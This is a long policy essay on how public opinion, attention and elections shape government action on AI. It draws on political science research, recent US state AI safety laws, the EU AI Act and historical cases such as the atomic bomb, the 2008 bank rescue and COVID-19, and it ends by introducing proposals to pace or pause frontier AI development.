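*Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) compared changes in Americans' preferences with changes in policy between 1935 and 1979. When both changed, they moved in the same direction about two thirds of the time, and more often when the shift in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was prominent. But policy didn't change at all in about a third of cases, so it moved with opinion in a little under half of all cases.

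Large shifts in public opinion are also rare. *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988) examined 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked more than once. On 58% of them, opinion moved by less than six percentage points. Only 13% of the significant changes were as large as 20 points, and those usually took many years. By that standard, the 14-point rise in Pew's measure of concern about AI in 2023 was fast, though Pew's question measured a feeling rather than support for a policy. A government that waited for another big shift would probably wait too long, and it doesn't need one to have majority support, because polls already show large majorities for regulating AI.

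Majority support is often not enough to change policy. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in federal policy, and checked whether the change happened within four years. Changes favoured by a narrow majority happened about 30% of the time, compared with about 43% for those favoured by 80% of the public.

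They also used a statistical model to estimate how much influence middle-income people, affluent people (those at the 90th percentile of income) and interest groups each had. Once the model accounted for the other two groups, the chance of a policy change stayed near 30% whether few or many middle-income people favoured it. For the affluent, the chance rose from 18% when one in five favoured a change to 45% when four in five did. Some journalists went further than the study and reported that the United States was an oligarchy.

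Critics replied that the method can't reliably separate the influence of two groups who usually want the same things. Bashir (2015) simulated a country in which average citizens had just over half as much influence as the affluent. In more than 20% of the simulations, the method wrongly found that average citizens had essentially none. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, counted only the 185 questions on which majorities of the two groups disagreed. The affluent got their way on 53% of them, which could easily be chance. Their advantage was somewhat larger in getting new policies adopted. Changes that only the affluent favoured passed 37% of the time, compared with 26% for changes that only the middle group favoured.

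These criticisms seriously weaken the claim that average citizens have no influence, but not the finding that the system favours the status quo, which matters more for AI. Bashir found that even when at least 80% of affluent people wanted a change, it happened only 52% of the time. If AI is typical, a rule with 80% support has slightly less than an even chance of becoming policy within four years, during which a capability that doubles every six months grows 256-fold.

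The study is only a rough guide, because its data end in 2002 and cover every kind of federal policy. Its "affluent" group had household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, so it provides little evidence about the influence of AI executives.

### Why attention matters more than a majority

A large majority can lose if the issue has low salience, meaning that it matters little to people compared with other issues. Politicians who want to keep their seats care most about the voters who might change sides. Suppose 80% of voters favour an AI safety law and 20% oppose it, but only one supporter in 100 would change their vote over it, compared with one opponent in ten. Supporters who would switch then make up 0.8% of the electorate and opponents who would switch make up 2%, so a politician would lose more votes than they gained by backing the law.

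In this invented example, backing the law gains more votes than it loses once more than 2.5% of the law's supporters would change their vote over it. If opponents cared twice as much, the threshold would be 5%. It would also be higher if an AI company threatened to fund campaigns against anyone who backed the law. How much public attention a government needs therefore depends on how strongly opponents resist, which may be one reason researchers haven't found a general threshold.

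*Who Leads?* describes research on Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. When more Americans name the economy, health, the environment or foreign trade, Congress tends to devote a larger share of its hearings to that issue. This doesn't show whether the public or Congress moves first, since hearings also make news.

US states provide similar evidence. In 2012 the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found that state policies often differ from what the majority wants, but less often on salient issues. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* confirms with newer data that the two still often differ.

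Some evidence contradicts this. Most researchers start with poll questions and look for matching policies, but *Democracy's Denominator* (Barabas, 2016) started with hundreds of issues on the national agenda between 1947 and 2000 and looked for matching polls. Public opinion was mostly unrelated to what the government did, and on highly salient issues the relationship was negative. Barabas also found that polls often don't cover the options the government has. Polls about AI have the same problem, as the White House's choice between 90 days and 30 showed. Public attention probably does more to make a government address an issue than to make it do what most people want.

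### How attention turns into law

For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. He described three processes that develop largely separately: people come to see something as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and the political situation changes, perhaps because of an election or a change in the national mood. A law can pass when all three coincide, which Kingdon called a policy window. The window may close within weeks if attention moves elsewhere or officials feel they have dealt with the problem. Public concern can help open a window, but a law can pass only if someone has drafted the bill before it closes.

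Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that policy in most fields stays nearly still for years and then moves abruptly. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* notes that the same institutions produce both the many small adjustments and the occasional radical break. This happens because people and governments can attend to only a few things at once. Congress leaves most subjects to specialists, such as committee members, the officials they oversee and the lobbyists they both know. These people seldom change much. Presidents and party leaders can deal with only a handful of subjects, but when a subject reaches them, outsiders join in and may describe it differently.

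*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) uses nuclear power as one of its examples. In the 1950s a small group of officials, scientists and companies ran nuclear policy, and most press coverage treated the technology as progress. Critics later drew attention to its dangers and took their case to the courts, Congress and state regulators. After 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island, US utilities ordered no new reactors for decades. If AI policy works the same way, the weak federal response of 2025 and 2026 is poor evidence that the next response will also be weak.

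Public attention also fades. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". At first, experts know about a problem but the public doesn't. An alarming event then convinces people that the problem is serious and that the government can solve it. As they gradually learn how much a solution would cost and what they would have to give up, most lose interest. After that the issue gets only occasional attention, although agencies created during the alarm often survive.

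Downs thought the public was most likely to lose interest in a problem when it doesn't hurt most people directly, its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it stops being exciting. AI fits the first two conditions fairly well, since few people have suffered serious harm from it and about half of US adults use chatbots. It fits the third less well, because companies keep releasing new models and AI agents keep doing alarming things. Interest in AI as a whole may last even if interest in a particular danger, such as AI agents breaking into computers, fades after a few months.

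Government action can also reduce public demand for more. In a 1995 paper, Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat. When policy moves in the direction people want, fewer of them ask for more. A weak AI law could therefore use up the opportunity to pass a stronger one while the danger was still growing. There is no sign yet that this has happened. Demand for regulation in Annenberg's survey was no lower after Trump's June order, though many respondents may not have heard of it.

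### State laws that few voters asked for

Specialists did most of the work on the AI safety laws in California and New York. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut the models down, and pay for outside audits. The bill got plenty of attention from elites, with AI researchers, investors, actors and members of Congress arguing about it in public. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

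Newsom then asked a group of academics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers, and that someone collect incident reports. Wiener put versions of these ideas into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto.

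New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have banned developers from releasing a model if the release created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after she and legislative leaders agreed to drop the ban and cut the fine to $1 million. The result closely resembles California's law. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York has opened registration for the companies the act covers.

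| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main companies covered | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework | Publish a safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
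| Largest fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million |

California also protects employees who report serious dangers. A less noticed rule requires large developers to regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The public can't obtain these summaries, so the law may help officials, but not voters, learn about hidden progress.

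Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass all three state laws.

These cases suggest that a government can regulate AI with very little public awareness if legislators have a bill ready and at least one powerful company supports it. General public support probably made the bills safer to vote for, but legislators didn't need a popular movement.

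Working quietly has a drawback, though. Gilens and Page cite the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's suggestion that business groups tend to beat ordinary citizens when a conflict is narrow and few people can see it. The changes to the RAISE Act fit that description. Hardly any voters would have known that the bill once banned dangerous releases, so voters could not have punished anyone for removing the ban. Neither law lets the state stop a company from releasing a model.

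California's law could also go out of date. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a company that learned to train a dangerous model with less computing power could fall outside it. The law therefore has a state agency recommend changes to the definition each year, but the legislature would still have to adopt them.

### What the 2026 midterms showed

The other route to a law is through voters. In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and they take control in January 2027. AI was newly prominent in the campaign. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale (2026), reports that candidates of both parties talked about job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

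Although AI was a prominent issue, it did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from Transformer, a publication about AI policy. But the article found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups that favour AI safety did well. It concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

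The results for the campaign groups may matter more than how many votes the issue of AI decided. Politicians who feared that opposing AI companies would end their careers now have some evidence that it won't. In the earlier example, this lowers the share of supporters who must care about a law before a politician gains by backing it. The evidence isn't strong, because it's hard to tell why any one candidate won when the swing to one party was so wide. Politicians who want to regulate AI will probably find it encouraging anyway.

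The campaign also shows that voters' attention affects which AI problems Congress takes up first. A Congress that responds to voters will have more reason to start with children, jobs and electricity bills than with whether a company may let its models run its research, although that decision could come sooner and be harder to undo. Legislators could use the general interest in AI to pass rules on such matters too, but voters might not notice if they didn't.

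Elections also happen on fixed dates. If a capability jump came in December 2026, Americans would wait 23 months for the next national election. The prospect of being judged then can lead politicians to respond earlier, but only if they expect voters to remember.

### From proposal to enforcement

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a comprehensive law can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, national governments and the European Parliament agreed on a text in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. Some bans applied six months later, and duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began in August 2025. The Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2026. It can now evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever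 is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*).

One advantage of the delay was that it gave legislators time to add rules for general-purpose models, which the 2021 proposal lacked. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal, while they were still negotiating. If the EU had passed the original text within a year, the law would have largely missed the most important AI systems, and fixing it might have taken another long negotiation. Even so, 44 months passed between the release of ChatGPT and the day the Commission could enforce the new rules.

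Governments can act much faster in an emergency. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, and within a week the US Treasury had asked Congress for $700 billion to rescue the financial system. Many voters were furious about bailing out banks, and the House of Representatives rejected the plan on 29 September. Share prices plunged, and four days later the House passed an amended version, which President George W. Bush signed. Public awareness was extremely high, but Congress acted because leaders of both parties feared a financial collapse more than the voters' anger.

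A government can move even faster if it already has the legal power to act. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' data. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority used existing privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The authority was also acting on objections to how OpenAI collected training data and checked users' ages.

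The last column of the table shows how much a capability would grow over each period if it doubled every six months. AI did not improve at that rate throughout these years.

| Measure | Period | Length | Growth |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| EU AI Act | Proposal to enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 63 months | about 1,500-fold |
| EU AI Act | Proposal to entry into force | 39 months | about 90-fold |
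| California | Introduction of SB 1047 to SB 53 in force | 23 months | 14-fold |
| New York | Introduction of the RAISE Act to the act in force | 22 months | 13-fold |
| White House order | Announcement of Mythos Preview to signature | 2 months | 26% |
| US bank rescue | Collapse of Lehman Brothers to signature | 18 days | 7% |
| Italian order on ChatGPT | Data leak to order | 10 days | 4% |

The comparison makes the ordinary laws look faster than they were, because it times them from when a bill was proposed, and people had usually worried about the problem for some time before that. The last three measures are timed from the event itself. These fast measures were also simpler, since one was voluntary, one mostly spent money and one applied an existing law. None of them set up a new system for inspecting a technology, which takes time even when everyone agrees. The earlier hypothetical timetable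 of 36 months falls between the state laws and the EU's full 63 months.

### Does attention lead to better laws?

Getting a government to act quickly is only useful if it acts well. Anton Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, argues that attention to AI will peak at a bad time. He expects some years between the wide use of human-level AI and superintelligence. During those years, people will care enormously about AI, and governments will consider drastic measures that would have seemed absurd before. Those measures could be wise or disastrous, and AI will meanwhile make it harder to choose among them.

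Leicht expects AI to disrupt politics in three ways. If it replaces many office workers, including wealthy people with political influence, angry voters may demand crackdowns or social programmes that can't last. Countries without access to the best AI may fall behind, and some may attack a rival before it gets stronger. Slow-moving institutions may also lose track of what AI can do. Alarming events might normally help them catch up, but so many could happen at once that officials couldn't tell which mattered. Leicht compares preparing for these disruptions to building a dam, and says the concrete "should be poured with a steady hand."

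Leicht advises against spending much effort now on detailed policies for superintelligence, because nobody knows enough about it. He favors work on AI's effects on jobs, wider access to advanced AI, and officials' ability to understand it. His advice assumes that takeoff will be fairly slow. A fast takeoff would leave little time for political turmoil to develop, and a government that had put off thinking about superintelligence would have no plan for it.

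The midterms support part of his argument, since jobs were one of the main AI issues and human-level AI had not yet replaced most office workers. The bank rescue supports another part, since the Treasury's first draft was only three pages long and would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. Congress added oversight, but a government frightened by AI might also ask for sweeping powers and get less scrutiny.

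Calm periods have not produced strong laws either. When few people are paying attention, a small number of opponents can block or weaken a bill, as happened in New York. Public attention makes this riskier for them. Leicht partly agrees, since he thinks ambitious proposals will become politically possible only once AI is a prominent public issue.

Public attention can break a deadlock, as it did with American drug law. Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the drug industry in 1959 and introduced a bill in 1961, but by June 1962 his colleagues had stripped out much of it. On 15 July the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept thalidomide off the US market. The drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Congress restored and strengthened the bill, and President Kennedy signed it on 10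 October, 87 days after the article.

The new law required companies to prove that a drug worked before they could sell it. That requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was dangerous rather than ineffective, but Kefauver's staff had spent years on the subject and the law has lasted. The case supports the reply to Leicht more than Leicht's own argument. An important difference from AI is that Congress in 1962 was dealing with a frightening drug in an otherwise normal year, and thalidomide had not put voters out of work.

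## What has happened when decisions came before public opinion?

Voters had already read about thalidomide when Congress strengthened the drug law in 1962, but governments have made much larger decisions before most people had a settled opinion or even knew there was anything to decide. Almost nobody knew about the atomic bomb until the United States used it. Voters knew about the bank rescue of 2008, and many were furious. In the first weeks of COVID-19, ordinary people changed their minds roughly as fast as officials did, and some changed their behaviour sooner.

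### The atomic bomb

President Franklin Roosevelt and a small circle of officials, officers and scientists decided to build the atomic bomb. At its peak, the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people and was about as large as the American car industry, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. By 1944 it needed more money than officials could quietly take from other budgets, so Congress authorised $800 million under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight legislators knew what the money was for, as the reporter Catie Edmondson explains in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

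Other legislators became suspicious. Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, described "a growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress about the project's cost and members' inability to find out officially what it was. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating wartime waste, had asked about the spending, but the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, persuaded him to drop the matter, according to the National Constitution Center. Stimson told Truman about the project after Truman became president in April 1945, less than four months before the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

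The original reason for hurrying had disappeared by then. American leaders had feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but the German programme never got far, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. In July, 70 of the project's scientists signed a petition asking Truman to give Japan a chance to accept stated surrender terms before he used the bomb, but it never reached him. Because so few people knew about the project, hardly anyone could ask whether using the bomb on Japan required a new decision now that the race with Germany was over.

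Public opinion formed within days. Truman announced the bomb on 6 August, and the government published a general technical account on 12 August. In a Gallup poll conducted from 10 to 15 August, 85% of Americans approved of using it on Japanese cities, 10% disapproved and 5% had no opinion. In late August, 69% called the bomb's development a good thing and 17% called it a bad thing.

These answers don't show that Americans would have approved in advance. They judged the decision just as the war ended, and nearly everything they knew about the bomb came from the government that had dropped it. Many later changed their minds. By 1998, 61% called the bomb's development a bad thing, according to Gallup. In a more recent Pew survey reported by Mahoning Matters, 35% thought the bombings were justified, 31% thought they weren't and 33% weren't sure.

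Americans were much less clear about what to do next. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) cites surveys from September 1945 in which about 70% did not want to share the secret of the bomb with other countries, although 90% thought the United States couldn't keep it for long. In October, 67% wanted the great powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17% wanted the United Nations Security Council to control them. Many people also believed there was a single "atomic secret" that would let the Soviet Union build a bomb if it got out. Scientists kept explaining, with little success, that the basic physics was already public and that the hard part was the industrial effort.

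### A law within a year, but no treaty

War Department lawyers had begun drafting a law on atomic energy before Hiroshima, and Congress received the resulting May-Johnson bill on 3 October 1945. It allowed serving officers to hold the most powerful posts in a new atomic energy commission, and set prison terms of up to ten years for breaking its secrecy rules.

The bill horrified many of the scientists who had built the bomb. Now free to speak publicly, they gave interviews and sent representatives to Washington with plans to meet senators three times a week. Truman withdrew his support before the end of November, according to Garisto's account for the American Physical Society. In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill that put civilians in charge. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, 360 days after Hiroshima.

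Wartime secrecy still damaged the law. In February 1946, while Congress was debating the McMahon bill, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Legislators changed a section called "Dissemination of Information" into one called "Control of Information", which made all information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone thought of it. That rule is still in force. The act also stopped the United States from sharing such information with Britain and Canada, which had helped to build the bomb. Roosevelt had promised Britain continued cooperation, but Congress had never seen the agreements. McMahon later told Winston Churchill that if Congress had seen them, there would have been no McMahon Act. Congress relaxed the rules for private reactors in 1954 and for close allies in 1958.

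Efforts to put atomic energy under international control failed. In March 1946, a group led largely by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed that a United Nations agency own the world's uranium and run every dangerous stage of atomic work. The financier Bernard Baruch, whom Truman had chosen to present the American plan, made it tougher. He removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and required a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave up much. The Soviet Union responded by proposing that all countries destroy their atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, at a time when only the United States had any. In December the Baruch Plan received ten votes in favour, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

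The domestic law was easier to pass because a majority in Congress could decide who ran American laboratories, while a treaty needed Stalin's agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe think international control would probably have failed for any of several reasons, including mistrust that had been growing since early 1945. An earlier public debate therefore probably would not have saved it.

Secrecy did weaken the attempt, though. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready, and Churchill responded that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Most serious work on a plan began only after Hiroshima. Oppenheimer's group relied on treating nuclear fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb, an idea other scientists criticised soon after the plan became public. With a year or two more of open discussion, the group might have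 dropped it.

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in August 1949. The number of nuclear bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

### The bank rescue of 2008

In 2008 the public knew there was a crisis, but few people could judge the proposed remedy. Three days after Lehman Brothers collapsed, Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke reportedly told congressional leaders that without action there might be no economy by Monday. The Treasury wanted up to $700 billion to buy mortgage-backed securities, and even banks couldn't agree on what those securities were worth.

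Poll results conflicted. In a Pew survey that September, 57% said the government was doing the right thing by potentially investing billions to keep financial institutions and markets secure. In a *Los Angeles Times*/Bloomberg poll taken over the same few days, 55% said it was not the government's responsibility to bail out private companies with taxpayers' money. Most respondents probably had strong feelings about bankers but no settled view of the plan.

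Couch, Foster and colleagues write in *An Analysis of the Financial Services Bailout Vote* that members of Congress feared an economic collapse if they did nothing and defeat at the polls if they bailed out Wall Street. The House rejected the bailout bill by 228 votes to 205, and the S&P 500 fell almost 9% that day. Four days later the House passed a new version by 263 to 171. The bill had grown from the Treasury's three-page draft to 451 pages, and included an estimated $150 billion of unrelated provisions that helped to win votes. Tahoun found that legislators' votes were associated with their own shareholdings, but warned that it is hard to tell from the data whether they acted from self-interest or from a sincere belief that the economy needs banks.

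Eleven days after the president signed the bill, the Treasury announced that it would spend $250 billion of the money on stakes in banks. The law allowed this, and it may well have been the better policy, but voters and legislators had spent two weeks arguing mainly about a different plan.

The government recovered about $442 billion on the $426 billion it invested in the rescue, although after inflation this may have been a small loss. The rescue stayed unpopular. *Tough Votes, Mixed Support* (Heimlich, 2010) reports that in June 2010, 49% of Americans said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had supported it, while 14% said they would be more likely to.

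Few legislators seem to have lost their seats over the 2008 bank rescue. The Hill's *A ‘yes’ on bailout doesn’t mean a ‘no’*, written two weeks after the November 2008 election, judged the effect negligible despite thousands of angry letters and calls. The Monkey Cage's *Which Roll Call Votes Hurt the Democrats?* (2010) estimated how several votes affected Democratic incumbents in contested House races that year. Supporting the health care law lowered their vote share by about 4.5 percentage points and supporting the economic stimulus by 2.8, but supporting the bank rescue had no measurable effect. One suggested reason is that Democrats had political cover, because a Republican president had proposed the rescue and many Republicans had voted for it.

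That analysis leaves out contests within parties. In 2010 Utah Republicans denied Senator Bob Bennett renomination, and his vote for the rescue was one of their main complaints. The analysis also can't measure lost trust in government, which angry voters can't easily express when both parties supported the same policy.

### COVID-19 and the arithmetic of growth

In early 2020, the public had to form opinions while COVID-19 infections were doubling every few days. Known US infections rose from a few dozen to about 200,000 during March. Nearly three in four American voters supported a national quarantine by late March, and about one in four Americans opposed social distancing measures, though hardly anyone had held a view on either a few weeks earlier.

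Governors and local officials made most of the decisions about closures, often with emergency powers, but many people stopped visiting businesses without waiting for an order. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone records to compare visits to businesses in neighbouring areas with different rules. Overall, visits fell by 60%, and legal restrictions explained only about seven percentage points of that.

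This is encouraging evidence about how quickly people can adapt, but the virus was a personal danger, and people could reduce their risk by staying at home. Someone who fears an AI company's next training run can't do anything comparable.

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people underestimate exponential growth because they tend to extend it in a straight line. The error persists even when people are paid for correct answers, have mathematical training, or are given an example as concrete as duckweed spreading across a pond. More data points don't help much either. This suggests that people could watch one new AI model after another and still expect too little of the next few.

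In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) tested whether correcting these misperceptions would change people's support for distancing. They ran three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020.

In one study, participants guessed the total number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses rose almost in a straight line and were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average, participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%, and conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

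In another experiment, half the participants first read a short warning that US cases were doubling every three days and that many people wrongly imagine steady growth. Their guesses about recent cases followed the real curve more closely than the other half's, and they supported social distancing more strongly (p = 0.019).

In their last experiment, Lammers and colleagues told participants the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then asked for the number 15 days later. Half answered directly, and the others worked up to the answer in three-day steps. Starting from 1,000 cases, the correct answer would be 32,000, after five doublings, but someone who adds 1,000 cases every three days gets 6,000. Those who worked in steps gave final estimates about 2.7 times as high as the others' and were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown (p = 0.024). A statistical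 analysis suggested that the higher estimates explained the extra support.

The article reports p-values for support but not how far it rose, so the effect may have been small. Lammers and colleagues also measured attitudes right after the exercise, not later behavior. They had more success than earlier researchers, perhaps because people learn this lesson more easily when the growth threatens them. Earlier work found something similar among Israelis who had lived through hyperinflation.

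People can also support a policy without understanding the arithmetic behind it. In *What Makes Young People Think Positively About Social Distancing*, a study of young Germans in 2020, 39% of participants strongly underestimated exponential growth in an example. Most still supported distancing, and in one invented scenario 91% found it "totally okay" for a student to insist on distancing.

Confirmed US cases grew about eightfold between 24 March and 8 April, compared with 32-fold on the textbook curve, partly because people had changed their behaviour. Some participants who got the arithmetic wrong may therefore have given better forecasts than those who got it right. AI progress could also slow if governments intervene or developers run out of chips or ideas. Asking people to work through a trend in steps would still help them see what it implies, as long as nobody presents the trend as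 certain.

Intense public attention to COVID-19 did not lead to much preparation for the next pandemic. The disease caused roughly 15 to 35 million more deaths than normal worldwide. Billions of people had experienced the danger themselves, which should have made this one of the easiest cases for lasting investment. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years on better vaccines, tests and early warning, but Congress never funded anything close to that amount. Governments have also done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment or clean indoor air.

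### The dangers of deciding first

How much harm it does to decide early depends partly on what people can change once they have had time to think.

| Decision | What people later changed | What nobody could undo |
|---|---|---|
| Building and using the atomic bomb | The plan for a military role in running atomic energy, and limits on private reactors and cooperation with allies | The deaths, and other countries' knowledge that such a bomb works |
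| Rescuing the banks | The government's stakes in banks, which it sold | Investors' experience of a large rescue, which may encourage them to expect another |
| Responding to COVID-19 | Closures and most emergency orders | The deaths, and much of the schooling that children missed |

A small group working in secret can also mislead itself. In a war plan of January 1946, American planners assumed that the air force would have 196 atomic bombs, but the country had about seven at the end of that year. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, believed the Soviet Union was many years from a bomb. Several leading scientists disagreed and were closer to the truth, but his security rules kept them from arguing their case properly. After the war the public trusted Groves more than other forecasters because people expected him to have the most secret information. The heads of AI companies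 now have a similar advantage because they have seen models that outsiders haven't. Their forecasts are worth hearing for that reason, but they could still be wrong.

Rules made in a hurry can be bad because legislators miss things or agree to unrelated spending to win votes. But more time doesn't fix a law if the people writing it lack essential information. The McMahon Act took ten months of debate, counting from the May-Johnson bill, and still harmed relations with Britain because of what Congress had not been told.

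Emergency measures can outlast the emergency. The Manhattan Project's methods, including hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress, became the model for later secret programmes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). In March 2020, US officials used a public health law to expel migrants at the border without the usual asylum process. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention decided in April 2022 that the expulsions were no longer necessary, but several states sued and the policy lasted until May 2023. By contrast, the Treasury's power to make new commitments under the bank rescue ended after two years because Congress had put an expiry date in the law.

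People who feel that a decision was imposed on them may also take away the government's power to make the next one. Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 US states that had passed laws weakening public health powers by September 2021. Some of those laws corrected real overreach, but they will also make it harder for officials to act quickly in a pandemic deadlier than COVID-19. Similarly, a government that used emergency powers in response to a false alarm about AI could lose them before a real emergency.

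### When waiting is worse

These dangers have to be weighed against the harm done while people make up their minds. When infections double every three days, a delay of one week multiplies them by five, and two weeks by 25. Officials who spent those weeks consulting the public would have chosen a much larger epidemic, even if they thought they were only postponing a choice. Some consultation could have happened earlier, since experts had warned of a pandemic for years, but it could not have covered the details of a virus nobody had seen.

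The bank rescue is a less certain example. The House's first vote gave opponents a real say, but the bill it rejected already contained the main oversight provisions. Over the next four days, Congress mostly added higher deposit insurance, tax breaks and unrelated measures. Share prices fell sharply after the rejection, but they also fell after the law passed, so it is hard to tell how much damage the delay did. But waiting for a majority of voters to understand mortgage securities would probably have taken until the crisis was over.

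Speed was hardest to justify with the atomic bomb. Waiting could have been disastrous while Germany might have been building one. After that danger passed, officials could have reconsidered how to use the bomb and whether to tell the Soviet Union first, though a long delay might have cost many lives in the continuing war with Japan. They did discuss its use, but mainly with people already in the project or the government.

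The case for acting before opinion forms is therefore strongest when waiting would cause permanent harm and the action itself can be undone. By that standard, an official who temporarily blocks the release of an AI model's weights has a better case than one who approves it, because the official can lift the block later but nobody can recall released weights. A block may still be the wrong choice, since it can delay useful medical research or help a foreign competitor, but whoever wants to take the irreversible step should have to give the better reasons.

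### Where the comparison with AI fails

The US government owned the atomic bomb, so once the public knew about it, voters could use Congress to influence how the country controlled it. Private companies develop frontier AI, and they can make important decisions without asking any government. An official today may be in the position of Senator Truman, who was responsible for public money but couldn't find out how it was being spent, rather than that of Stimson, who knew. AI is also already in use throughout the economy, so restricting it affects far more people than restricting uranium did in 1946.

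In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe listed secrecy as another difference, describing AI as more public and widely held than nuclear technology had been. That difference has shrunk because companies now keep some of their most capable models to themselves, although rivals tend to catch up within months. The other differences they listed still matter. Inspectors can verify a nuclear test or follow a supply of uranium more easily than they can check what a company is training. A country that can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but there is no obvious level of AI capability at which a government or company would stop wanting more.

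The bombing of Hiroshima and the collapse of Lehman Brothers each happened on a particular day, and almost everyone soon agreed that something enormous had happened. AI produces a continuing series of smaller shocks, which gives people more chances to learn and correct mistakes than officials had in 1945. But there may never be a week when everyone turns to the same question, and a policy designed for one model may be out of date when the next arrives. COVID-19 is the closest of the three cases in this respect, because it kept growing and returned in waves. However, officials could count COVID-19 hospital patients and deaths, and nobody has an equally clear measure of how dangerous AI has become.

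It can also be hard to tell whether AI has crossed a threshold. Within days, Anthropic revised its answer on whether it had met its own threshold for dramatically faster progress, and METR spent over eleven weeks at the company trying to measure the speed-up. Officials in 1945 had many doubts about the bomb, but the test in the New Mexico desert on 16 July made it immediately clear that it worked.

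## Can AI development be slowed to give society time?

If officials can't tell when AI is about to cross a dangerous threshold, they could make companies approach it more slowly. Pacing means limiting how fast frontier AI capability grows, while a pause stops development for a time. By December 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for some form of pacing. Anthropic was trying it on a small scale, and members of Congress had drafted a bill that would let officials impose it.

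### Earlier attempts to arrange a pause

A 2023 open letter asked AI companies to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, this is because each company may believe it should keep going since it is more careful than its rivals, and none could be confident that the others would stop.

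*Coordinated Pausing* describes four possible arrangements. In all of them, companies test their models for dangerous capabilities, pause if a model fails, and resume only when they meet certain safety thresholds. The loosest version is voluntary and relies on public pressure. Companies could also agree among themselves to pause, or they could share one auditor and all pause if any company's model failed. The strictest is a law that requires both the tests and the pause, and it is the only one that binds companies unwilling to take part.

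In June 2026, Anthropic revived the idea of slowing AI development, writing that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company wanted the industry to agree on a way to do this in case AI began improving itself faster than society could manage the consequences. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, rather than private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules.

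### Amodei's three steps and five principles

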